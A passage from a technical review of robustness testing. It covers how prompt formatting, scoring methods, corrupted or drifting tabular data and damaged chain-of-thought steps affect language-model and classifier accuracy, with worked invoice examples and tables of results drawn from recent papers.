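When scores vary widely across formats, the choice of format can change which of two models looks better. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had 11 models write database queries after looking up the database's structure in files. The files held the same information in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact format designed for language models. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models.

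| Format | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| YAML | 84% | 73% |
| Markdown | 72% | 80% |
| JSON | 73% | 79% |
| TOON | 75% | 70% |
| Mean | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Spread | 12 points | 10 points |

Testing only with YAML would put Claude 11 points ahead of DeepSeek, while testing only with Markdown would put DeepSeek 8 points ahead. Over all four formats, the models are half a point apart, which suggests that they are about equally good and that the choice of format affects the score more than the choice of model.

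Averaged over all 11 models, accuracy ranged only from 72.3% to 75.4% across the formats, and the differences were not statistically significant. Format still affected individual models, but different models did best with different formats, so the effects partly cancelled out in the average. Llama 4 Maverick scored 51% with JSON and 71% with Markdown, while GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by less than 2 points.

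McMillan ran each combination only once. If the main experiment's 8,401 runs were evenly divided, each combination had about 100 questions, so chance could move a score by several points. The models also had to search the files, so some of the differences may come from finding information rather than reading it. In one case, Claude Haiku needed 16 searches with TOON and 3 with YAML.

### Padding and typos on newer models

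The models Sclar and colleagues tested are now several generations old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. One group of changes, which the paper calls padding, added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt. Another group consisted mostly of typos and deleted, split or merged words, but also included extra spaces. The table shows how many points were lost between the clean prompt and the worst change in each group.

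| Model | Padding | Word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models are sensitive to prompt changes in much the same way as smaller open ones. The table supports this for word-level changes but not for padding, where Llama 3.1 8B lost more than ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.5. A test of typos therefore can't replace a test of formatting.

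Even a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, and padding with quotation marks or line breaks disrupted the ranking most. When Romanou and colleagues added increasing amounts of padding to prompts for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, extra spaces and line breaks reduced performance only a little, but quotation marks reduced it more sharply.

### The enterprise benchmark

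In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) at ServiceNow, a business software company, tested 11 models on four tasks more typical of office systems than multiple-choice questions: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and filling in a set of fields from a request. They built the test material from 420 invented IT problems and changed the prompts in five ways.

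| Family | What changes | Mean score | Loss from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Spaces, punctuation, letter case, spelling, phrasing or tone | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Format | The reply must be in JSON, HTML, XML, Markdown or YAML instead of free text | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Cross-lingual | The material is in one language and the reply must be in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Multilingual | The whole prompt and the reply are in another language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
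| Positional | The order of sections, instructions or documents | 76.3 | 18.0 |

Only part of the general family is formatting noise as defined here, and the family's average also includes misspellings and paraphrases. The format family changes the layout of the output rather than the question, so it tests something different.

The score measures consistency. A judge model, GPT 4.1, compares the reply to the changed prompt with the reply to the original. The share of replies whose content differs is the content delta. For those replies, Bogavelli and colleagues check whether any measure of quality, such as completeness, has changed as well, and the share that has is the quality delta. The score is

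$$1-\Delta_{\text{content}}\times\Delta_{\text{quality}}.$$

If 50 of 100 replies differ in content and 15 of those also differ in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 on the scale in the table. An improvement in quality lowers the score as much as a decline does, and a model that gave the same poor summary every time would score 100.

To get a baseline, Bogavelli and colleagues ran the same prompt twice, which gave an average of 94.3, meaning that about 6% of replies changed in both content and quality.

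The paper's headline loss of "up to 40 percentage points" comes from the cross-lingual family, where Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92.8 to 53.4, and not from layout changes. Some individual output formats lowered scores even more. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 35.0 when replying in XML, with a standard deviation of 22.36 over five runs. Four runs at 25 and one at 75 would give exactly those figures, which suggests that whole tasks failed at once rather than quality dropping slightly throughout. Ministral 3 8B scored 96.3 with Markdown but only 58.0 with YAML, so a team that needs YAML would learn little from its average.

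Within a model family, larger models generally scored higher. Gemma 3 scored 75.9 with 4 billion parameters and 79.5 with 12 billion. Size mattered less between families, since Ministral and Llama 3.1 scored 20 points apart with 8 billion parameters each.

Bogavelli and colleagues also stress that Ministral beat GPT OSS 120B, a model 15 times its size, by 2.1 points. This is weaker evidence, because the overall score includes the baseline, which measures how repeatable a model's answers to an unchanged prompt are, and Ministral had the highest baseline of all, at 98.3. Ministral did not withstand changes better than the larger model. Measured from each model's own baseline, Ministral lost an average of 10.8 points over the five families, GPT OSS 120B lost 8.6 and GPT 5.2 lost only 2.7.

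The choice of judge is another weakness, because GPT 4.1 wrote the test data, graded most of the replies and came second in the ranking.

### Is the scorer at fault?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring programs that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. If one layout encourages full sentences and another single letters, such a program will score the two layouts differently even when the model's answers are equally accurate in both.

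One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, scoring the answers first by conventional rules and then with a judge model that checked whether they matched the correct answer in meaning. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under the rules ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the rankings of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't essential, because on mathematics problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave about equally stable results.

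Neither probability ranking nor exact matching is reliable in every setting. Probability ranking failed on the science questions, but Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, found the reverse for the same size of Gemma model. Over 52 tasks, the model's accuracy was 66% with probability ranking and 55% with exact matching, which requires the generated text to match the answer exactly. The standard deviation across formats was also about ten times larger with exact matching. One possible reason for the reversal is that each of their prompts included two solved examples, which show the model how to write its answer.

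The choice of scoring method can change which prompt format looks better. In a four-way classification task, Sclar and colleagues found that removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% with probability ranking. The same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2% when they instead checked whether the generated text began with the right answer. They don't specify the model for either result, so the reversal may not be due to scoring alone.

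Better scoring removes only part of the effect. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The other answers switched between right and wrong, but the average stayed steady because the gains and losses roughly balanced. The templates also reworded the instructions, so layout alone may have caused only some of these switches. A steady average is enough for comparing models, but a customer could still get a wrong answer because the template changed.

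### Separating wrong answers from unreadable ones

A scorer needs a third result besides "right" and "wrong", so that formatting failures aren't mistaken for wrong answers. It should return "unreadable" when the output contains no answer in the expected form. The tester keeps the raw output and has a person or a judge model review the outputs marked unreadable, ideally without knowing which format produced them. The following invented example uses 200 questions in two formats.

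| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer marks right | 160 | 120 |
| Scorer marks wrong | 36 | 30 |
| Scorer cannot read | 4 | 50 |
| Right among the unreadable | 3 | 38 |
| Accuracy by the scorer alone | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy after reading | 81.5% | 79.0% |

The spread falls from 20 points to 2.5, so the scorer caused 17.5 of those points. Dropping the unreadable answers from the total would be quicker, but it can mislead if the model departs from the expected layout mainly on hard questions. The reader should also check a sample of the answers marked wrong, because a rule that takes the first standalone capital letter would extract A from "A quick check gives B".

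Some unreadable outputs contain no answer at all. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), models had to write their answer inside a box marked with the placeholder ANSWER. For each of six prompt wordings, the paper reports accuracy, how often models returned the box with the placeholder still in it, and how often they answered without a box.

Sclar and colleagues used a similar measure, the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong. For the Falcon models, this share correlated with accuracy at 0.93 or higher, so the formats with low accuracy were mostly those where the model often gave no valid answer. The correlation was weaker for LLaMA-2, between 0.64 and 0.76.

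Whether an unreadable answer counts as a failure depends on the recipient. A person can understand "Yes, pay this one", but a payment program that accepts only the word APPROVE can't process it. A tester of the invoice system should therefore report both accuracies. The first estimates how often the system will work as built, and the second shows how much a better parser could recover.

### Reducing the losses

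Requiring a particular format can cause a model to give a wrong answer, which a parser can't correct. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking for JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown substantially lowered the accuracy of six open models, and that most of the loss came from the instruction itself. The models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and reformatted the answer in a second step. Most of the recent closed models the researchers tested lost little or no accuracy.

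For classification, Seleznyov and colleagues compared several ways to make a model less sensitive to the layout of its input. Batch calibration worked best. It calculates the average probability the model gives each category over a batch of items, then subtracts that average from each item's score. This reduces the effect of a format that pushes the model towards one category. Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats for six of eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. However, it assumes the categories are about equally common, and it deteriorated more than the other methods when 90% of the items belonged to one category. Additional training on varied formats raised accuracy much more but significantly reduced the spread for only one model.

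## Damaging records: missing values, wrong types and changed schemas

The schema of a record, such as a row in an invoice table, is the agreed list of its fields with their types and structure. Damage to a record, unlike a change of layout, can delete a value, change it, or move it to a field where it means something else. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, often processes the record next, and it may add up the wrong column without warning.

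### Missing, incorrect and redundant data

*A Catalog of Data Errors* sorts errors into three groups that make a useful checklist for building a test. Data are missing when a real value exists but the database lacks it, incorrect when the stored value does not match the real one, and redundant when the database holds information it doesn't need. The table applies some of the catalog's error types to invoices.

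| Group | Error type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing value | The due date is blank |
| Missing | Disguised missing value | The due date is 01/01/1900, because the form would not accept a blank |
| Missing | Missing row | An invoice never reached the table |
| Incorrect | Misfielded value | The tax is in the field for the total |
| Incorrect | Incorrect unit | The total is in dollars in a field meant for euros |
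| Incorrect | Incorrect reference | The supplier number belongs to a different supplier |
| Incorrect | Outdated data | The bank account is one the supplier has closed |
| Redundant | Duplicate row | The same invoice appears twice, under two spellings of the supplier's name |

Only the blank due date would fail a simple check that every field is filled and has the right type. A test that just deletes values and puts letters in number fields therefore covers only the errors that are easiest to catch.

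The catalog also separates errors from indicators, which are signs that something may be wrong. A salary of 205,000 in a company where most people earn between 40,000 and 80,000 is an indicator, since it could be a mistake or a senior manager's pay. A clean run should include some valid but unusual records like this to test whether the system rejects them.

The 35 types exclude errors in the schema itself, such as a missing column or a misspelled heading, but schema errors can cause errors in the data. If a database requires a middle name, people who don't have one will type something anyway, creating a disguised missing value.

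### How values go missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which values go missing. The names are confusing, because "missing at random" describes gaps that are not purely random.

| Mechanism | What the gaps depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the data | A faulty connection loses one total in twenty |
| Missing at random | Another field | Totals are missing from one supplier's handwritten invoices |
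| Missing not at random | The missing value itself | Clerks leave large totals blank until a manager approves them |

Deleting values at random imitates only the gaps left by a faulty connection, which are usually the easiest to repair. Suppose a company has ten unpaid invoices, eight for €100 and two for €4,000, so it owes €8,800. Two totals go missing, and a program fills each gap with the average of the other eight. If the gaps are random, the program's estimate of the debt will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. If clerks left the two large totals blank, the same method gives €100 for each and a total debt of €1,000.

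Missing values in real data often follow a pattern. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,100 columns with missing values in 398 public census tables. They trained models to use the other fields to predict which values were missing, and for 91% of the columns the predictions had an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of predicted gaps that were real with the share of real gaps the model found, and its maximum is 1. The scores may overstate how predictable the gaps are in columns that are mostly empty, because a model that always predicts a gap scores about 0.95 when 90% of the values are missing.

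The same three mechanisms apply to errors other than gaps. The free program tab-err has separate settings for the type of error, its mechanism and its rate. A tester could, for example, multiply 5% of the totals by ten, but only on invoices from abroad. Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026) used tab-err in *CURED*, a demonstration of damaging and repairing tables, and then ran an automatic cleaning method, which found about 65% of the errors under each mechanism. Cleaning improved the results of a later prediction task by 0.7% when the errors were completely random, and by about 3% when they depended on the data. Since the method found about the same share of errors in both cases, the most likely explanation is that the random errors had done less harm.

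To imitate the gaps in their own records, testers need to know which mechanism produced them. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict which values in a column are damaged. If the model does no better than one trained on shuffled damage positions, the damage looks completely random. If it does better but gets worse when the column itself is hidden, the damage depends on the column's own values. The method picked the right mechanism 89% of the time on average when it had the true values behind the gaps. With only the damaged table, it almost never identified completely random gaps, because the model could find them from the blanks themselves. The method is therefore most useful to someone who has a corrected copy of the data, such as old invoices that staff have checked against the originals.

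### One lost comma

Many systems exchange tables as comma-separated text, in which a value's position determines its field. Here is an invoice with its header:

```
invoice,date,supplier,net,tax,total,late_total
4417,2026-03-02,Harlow Paper,1250.00,250.00,1500.00,1575.00
```

The last field is the amount due if the company pays late. If a row loses a comma, two values merge and every later value moves one field to the left. These two rows have lost the first comma and the third:

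```
44172026-03-02,Harlow Paper,1250.00,250.00,1500.00,1575.00
4417,2026-03-02,Harlow Paper1250.00,250.00,1500.00,1575.00
```

| Field | Clean row | First comma lost | Third comma lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 4417 | 44172026-03-02 | 4417 |
| date | 2026-03-02 | Harlow Paper | 2026-03-02 |
| supplier | Harlow Paper | 1250.00 | Harlow Paper1250.00 |
| net | 1250.00 | 250.00 | 250.00 |
| tax | 250.00 | 1500.00 | 1500.00 |
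| total | 1500.00 | 1575.00 | 1575.00 |
| late_total | 1575.00 | (blank) | (blank) |

If the first comma is missing, the program tries to read "Harlow Paper" as a date and stops with an explicit error. If the third comma is missing, every filled field has an acceptable type. Some programs reject a row with too few values, but others fill the end of the row with blanks and would read the total as €1,575, overpaying by €75.

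The row has six commas, and losing any of the other five puts an unreadable value in a date or number field. If a tester deletes commas at random, five out of six damaged rows will fail visibly, and the test may make the system look safer than it is. It is better to delete each comma in turn and record each result.

Three simple checks would catch the silent error. The row has six values instead of seven, no supplier is called "Harlow Paper1250.00", and the net amount plus tax comes to €1,750, not €1,575. A person could also repair the row, since it is obvious where the comma belongs.

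JSON attaches a name to every value, so a lost comma makes the whole message invalid instead of shifting the fields. Wrong types are harder to notice. An invoice amount of `"10000.00"` is text because it is in quotation marks. If a program compares it as text with an approval limit of `"5000"`, it treats the invoice as below the limit because the character 1 sorts before 5. A €10,000 payment then goes through without approval.

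### Correct, flagged or silently wrong

Rejecting a malformed record is often the right response, but plain accuracy scores it as badly as a wrong payment. The score therefore needs three outcomes. A result is correct if it matches the answer for the clean record, flagged if the system stops or sends the record to a person, and silently wrong if the system passes on an incorrect result as if it were valid. In this invented example, two systems process the same 200 damaged invoices.

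| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 140 | 140 |
| Flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Silently wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Correct among results passed on | 93% | 74% |

Suppose a staff review costs €5 and a wrong payment costs €200. System A's mistakes and reviews would cost €2,250, and System B's would cost €10,050, although both systems are equally accurate.

A system that flags everything makes no silent errors, so the tester must also count flags in the clean run. Suppose the 200 damaged invoices arrive among 9,800 clean ones, and System B flags 0.5% of the clean ones, which adds €245 to its costs. System A would still be cheaper unless it flagged more than about 16% of the clean invoices.

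The tester also has to decide what counts as a flag. A language model may mention that a value is missing and still give a total. A person reading the answer would see the warning, but a payment program that extracts only the number would discard it. In an automated system, that result is silently wrong unless the warning stops the payment.

### Language models and damaged tables

Language models sometimes mention the damage. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025), both models tested acknowledged missing values in about 44% of answers when calculating a sum and 51% when calculating an average. Even so, Llama 3.1's accuracy on sums fell from 16% to 8%, a retention of 0.5 from a very low starting point. The models mentioned duplicate rows less often than missing values. That could be costly with invoices, because a model that adds up every row will count a duplicate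 invoice twice.

Stronger models still have trouble with damaged tables. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) asked 506 questions about tables with the kinds of inconsistencies that scraping, extraction or manual editing can introduce, which people can often spot and mentally correct. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since succeeded by stronger models, reached only 68% accuracy. They would probably have missed some of the questions on clean tables too, so the 68% doesn't measure how much of their clean-table accuracy they kept.

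The mistakes were mostly silent. Models tended to assume that a table was well formed, so they overlooked the damage or left out inconsistent entries instead of repairing them. A total that leaves out one inconsistent row looks just like a correct total. Warning the models in the prompt about possible damage helped, but only partly. Dutta and colleagues also found that a little extra training could teach models to detect and repair the damage on their own.

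### Damage in the training data

All these examples test how a finished system handles damaged records. Damaging the training data instead tests how good a model someone can build from flawed records. Results from one kind of test don't carry over to the other. An invoice classifier trained on five years of patchy data may work well on a complete invoice, while one trained on perfect data may fail on an invoice with a blank field.

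In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, Maurino (2026) proposes a profile that describes in three ways how a model's performance changes as its training data get worse. The tester trains the model on clean data, retrains it with 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the values in a field damaged, and measures every version on the same clean test set.

The error-performance correlation measures how closely the curve follows a straight line:

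$$\text{EPC}=-\rho(e,p),$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $p$ is the performance and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between them. A value near 1 means that performance falls steadily as errors increase, and a negative value means that it tends to rise. The size of the fall doesn't matter, so a model that drops from 0.800 to 0.796 in equal steps has an EPC of 1.

The area under the error-performance curve measures the size of the change:

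$$\text{AEPC}=\frac{\int_0^{e_{\max}}\left(p(e)-p_0\right)de}{p_0\,e_{\max}},$$

where $p_0$ is the performance with clean training data and $e_{\max}$ is the highest error rate. This equals the average retention over the whole range, minus one. An AEPC of −0.10 means that the model lost 10% of its clean performance on average.

The slope vector describes the shape. It divides the curve wherever performance changes direction and gives the slope of the best-fitting line for each part. Suppose a model has these invented scores:

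| Error rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The EPC is 0.90 and the AEPC is −0.11. The curve has two slopes, because performance falls by 0.031 for every ten points of error up to 60% and then rises by 0.010 for every ten points. Most of the loss comes between 40 and 60%, where performance falls by 0.080 for every ten points. Maurino presents the slopes as a way to find critical thresholds, but they miss the one at 40% because the curve doesn't change direction there, so the method averages the sudden drop with the gentle decline before it. Testers should look at the curve as well as the three measures.

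### When damage did not hurt

Maurino tried the profile with 14 kinds of classifier on two datasets. In the first, the models predicted whether a visitor would buy something, using records of 12,330 visits to an online shop. In the second, they predicted whether a loan was a good risk, using 1,000 German credit records. Each combination of classifier, error type and damaged field ran 30 times with different random seeds. Maurino kept the combinations in which performance at the 80% error rate differed significantly from performance on clean data and the AEPC was above 0.05 or below -0.05.

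| | Online shop | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 728 | 980 |
| Combinations kept | 44 | 77 |
| Performance improved | 40 | 66 |
| Performance fell | 4 | 11 |

In more than 90% of combinations, damaging the training data made no difference large or consistent enough to count. Where it did, performance usually improved. One classifier, which learns by stochastic gradient descent (small adjustments after each example), accounted for 81 of the 121 combinations kept. In the most striking case, outliers in the time visitors spent on administrative pages raised its F1 score by an average of 87%, until performance collapsed beyond the 60% error rate. F1 can't exceed 1, so the model must have been poor to begin with, scoring about 0.54 or lower when trained on clean data.

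Maurino suggests that the outliers made it easier to separate the rare class, the 15.5% of visits that ended in a purchase, but did not test this. All the classifiers also ran with default settings, so better tuning might have removed the effect. The combinations kept included none with mislabelled training data, even though Maurino tested error rates up to 80%. This casts some doubt on the whole experiment, because reversing most of the labels in a two-way classification should ruin almost any model. Anyone who reuses the tools should first check that the labels really change.

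### Searching for harmful patterns

Maurino damages a chosen field or group of fields, and most of that damage is harmless. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program, SAVAGE, that searches for harmful damage. The tester picks a type of error (missing values, wrong labels or the exclusion of certain rows) and the largest share of rows the program may damage. SAVAGE then tries simple conditions for choosing the rows, such as an age range. For each condition, it adjusts the details, damages the training data, trains the model and measures its performance on clean test data. It keeps the most harmful conditions, adds another field to each, and repeats the process until the harm stops increasing or the conditions reach a set length.

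SAVAGE produces a rule that a person can read. On a set of Indian diabetes records, its rule deleted values for people with diabetes who had at most two pregnancies and no family history of the disease. With 10% of rows damaged, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and with 30% it fell to 0.36. Patterns that earlier researchers had written by hand lowered F1 to 0.88 and 0.87 at the same damage rates.

Random damage had almost no effect in a similar comparison. The next table shows results, after an automatic cleaning step, for a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table reports AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so guessing scores 0.5.

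| Rows with missing values | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random damage, worst of 100 tries | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

How much missing data harms a model depends on which values go missing. On a set of employee records, Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 combinations of fields that the gaps could depend on. In 87% of them, even the worst version lowered AUC by less than 0.08. Only 16 combinations lowered it by 0.24 or more, and in all 16 the gaps depended on both the missing value itself and the outcome the model had to predict.

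Zhu and colleagues say in their summary that damaging around 5% of the data can severely reduce performance, but the losses they describe in detail begin at slightly higher rates. Missing values in just under 10% of a single column lowered AUC by more than 0.05 for most of the cleaning methods they tried, and 30% usually lowered it by more than 0.15. Wrong labels and excluded rows did more harm. On the census data, mislabeling or excluding up to 15% of rows brought every method's AUC below 0.6.

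These are worst cases, because SAVAGE uses the test results to choose the damage. Zhu and colleagues leave it to the user to reject unrealistic patterns, and it is sensible to ask what accident could have caused each one. Some patterns have an obvious cause. For example, lenders often lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default.

Structured gaps can also make a system's uncertainty estimates less reliable. Conformal prediction gives a range of values that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, and a system can send cases with wide ranges to a person. When SAVAGE removed about 23% of the values in one training column, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.7% of the time. For a version of conformal prediction designed to handle missing values, the figure was 89%.

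A tester can adapt both methods to test damage at use by training the model once on clean data, damaging only the incoming records, and then calculating the same profile or running the same search. This takes much less compute because it doesn't require training a new model for every error rate.

### Schema drift and validation

Schema drift is a change in the structure of incoming data after someone has built a system around the old structure. For example, a data supplier may add, drop or reorder columns. In *Auto-Validate* (2021), Song and He measured the effect on 11 prediction tasks from Kaggle, a data science competition website. They used XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. They left the training data unchanged but swapped the positions of text columns in the test data, so that a date might appear in the column for a time, for example. On the worst task,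 WalmartTrips, the score fell by 78%, a retention of 0.22.

Language models tolerate reordered columns better, at least when each heading moves with its column. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, shuffling the columns usually had only a small effect. Swapping two headings without moving the values would be a harder test.

The usual defence is validation, which means checking new data against rules before a model uses the data. Writing rules by hand for hundreds of columns takes a long time, and rules inferred automatically are often too strict. From a column of dates in March 2019, a program might infer that every date must fall in that month, and then reject every date in April. Song and He found that Google's validation tool raised false alarms on more than 90% of text columns when nobody corrected its suggested rules, and that Amazon's did so on more than 20%.

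Their own method looks for a pattern that is neither too narrow nor too broad, such as three letters, two digits and four digits for "Mar 01 2019". It uses an index built from 7 million other columns in Microsoft's systems to choose the pattern that would cause the fewest false alarms in similar columns. It also allows for a few values that don't fit. If 0.1% of the old values broke the pattern, it raises an alarm when the share jumps to 5% in the new ones, but not when it is 0.11%.

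In a test on 1,000 columns, 429 had no useful pattern, often because they contained ordinary language such as company names. On the other 571, the method avoided false alarms in 96% of cases and detected 88% of foreign columns. On the Kaggle tasks, it detected the swapped columns in 8 of 11 cases and raised no false alarms. One of the three it missed was WalmartTrips, where the swap did the most damage. A pattern checker can fail to distinguish two columns of ordinary words even if their meanings are quite different, so a tester should repeat the swap with validation on and measure how much of the loss remains.

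## Corrupting a model's intermediate reasoning

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it gives an answer. The model reads its earlier steps when it writes the next one, so one wrong step can make every later step wrong. The error may be the model's own or come from outside, for example when a tool returns a wrong value or the model misreads a damaged image. To measure the effect, a tester records the model's reasoning on a problem, cuts it off at a chosen step, inserts a change, lets the model continue, and counts how often it still reaches the right answer.

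Suppose a company buys six boxes of paper at €14 each, pays €9 for delivery and has a €20 credit with the supplier, so it owes €73. The tester changes the result of the first step in the model's working from 84 to 94. The model might continue in three ways.

| | Error spreads | Model corrects it | Model passes over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged step | 6 × 14 = 94 | 6 × 14 = 94 | 6 × 14 = 94 |
| Next step | 94 + 9 = 103 | Wait, 6 × 14 is 84. 84 + 9 = 93 | 84 + 9 = 93 |
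| Last step | 103 − 20 = 83 | 93 − 20 = 73 | 93 − 20 = 73 |
| Answer | €83 | €73 | €73 |

The responses in the last two columns get the same score, but only the model that wrote "Wait" clearly detected the error. The other may not have used the written step at all. This matters to anyone who checks a payment by reading the working, because working that the model didn't use doesn't explain its answer.

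### Seven changes to a model's own reasoning

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. It covered nine open reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought) with up to 32 billion parameters. The problems were 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 logic puzzles, all of which every model had already solved. The researchers cut each model's reasoning at the steps nearest to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length and made one of seven changes.

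| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| Benign | Add a correct step written by another model |
| Benign | Rewrite all the reasoning so far in different words |
| Neutral | Insert random characters into the last step until they make up a third of it |
| Neutral | Replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Adversarial | Add a plausible but wrong step |
| Adversarial | Add an invented mathematical fact |
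| Adversarial | Replace the last step with the start of reasoning about another topic |

The adversarial changes are meant to mislead, but nobody searched for the most harmful version of each, so they can still stand in for accidental errors.

Each model then continued its own damaged reasoning eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations. The researchers counted a problem as robust at least once if at least one of the eight answers was right, majority-robust if at least five were, and all-robust if all eight were. They relied mainly on the majority measure, which can be higher than single-run accuracy. If a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly each time, it will get at least five answers right on about 94% of problems and all eight right on only 17%.

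Majority robustness was close to perfect for most models and changes. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. The next table shows accuracy on the logic puzzles after wrong steps were inserted from the 30% point onwards. When five steps were inserted, the model wrote a paragraph of its own between them.

| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
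|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

These rates apply only to problems that all nine models could solve, so they probably overstate recovery on harder ones. Some of the failures would have happened even without the damage, and restarting the model from its undamaged reasoning would show how many.

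Adding the word "Wait" after the change helped most when the change had moved the model's reasoning to another topic. On the logic puzzles, with changes made at the 10% mark, adding "Wait" raised majority robustness by 20.5 points for the off-topic change and by about 3 points or less for each of the other six.

### When only the style changes

Rewriting the reasoning in different words lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to preserve the content. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the models expressing less doubt. They used a language model to label sentences that questioned the earlier reasoning, such as "Wait, is that correct?" These made up 15.3% of sentences in undamaged reasoning. After most changes, the share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. In the rewritten reasoning it was 6.8%, and it stayed low,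 at 7.6%, in the text the models wrote next. The rewriting seems to have removed the hesitant phrases, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less.

This explanation is plausible, but doubt isn't the only difference. Rewriting altered all the reasoning up to the cut, whereas the other changes affected one step. Rewriting also lost some content. GPT-5.1 judged 98% of the sampled rewrites equivalent to the originals in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. Deleting only the doubtful sentences, or rewriting everything except them, would test the explanation more directly.

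### The cost of recovering

A model can recover its accuracy by writing much more text, which takes time and money. The table shows the average change in reasoning length for four of the models, excluding the inserted text.

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +111% | +665% | −37% |
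| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +6% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +6% | +167% | −44% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404% | +390% | +502% | +625% | +331% |

A wrong step made eight of the nine models write only 9 to 32% more. An irrelevant paragraph had a much larger effect. QwQ-32B still answered nearly everything correctly after the Wikipedia text, but it wrote more than two and a half times as much, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

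Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so most of its extra text can't come from repairing an error. It also distorts the averages. Rewriting shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models, but the average across all nine shows an increase of 15 to 51%, depending on where the rewriting happens. Testers should therefore report the change in length for each model separately.

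### Training on flawed reasoning

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to recover from errors in its reasoning. Their test set, Perturbed-Math-100, has 100 competition problems, each with a first step that contains one subtle error. GPT-4o-mini wrote these steps, and the tested model had to continue as if it had written them. One problem involves a regular heptagon, which has seven equal sides and seven equal angles. The flawed step inverts the fraction in the formula for the interior angle, giving $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$, so the angle comes out as 252 degrees instead of about 129. A model could catch the error without knowing the formula, since no interior angle of a regular heptagon can exceed 180 degrees.

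The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and penalising wrong ones. One version was trained on problems alone, while the others were also given flawed first steps containing calculation errors (such as a dropped term), reasoning errors (such as a misapplied rule), or both. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Training | Clean problems | Flawed first step | Retention |
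|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% | 0.65 |
| Problems alone | 41% | 19% | 0.46 |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% | 0.57 |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% | 0.61 |
| With both | 41% | 24% | 0.59 |

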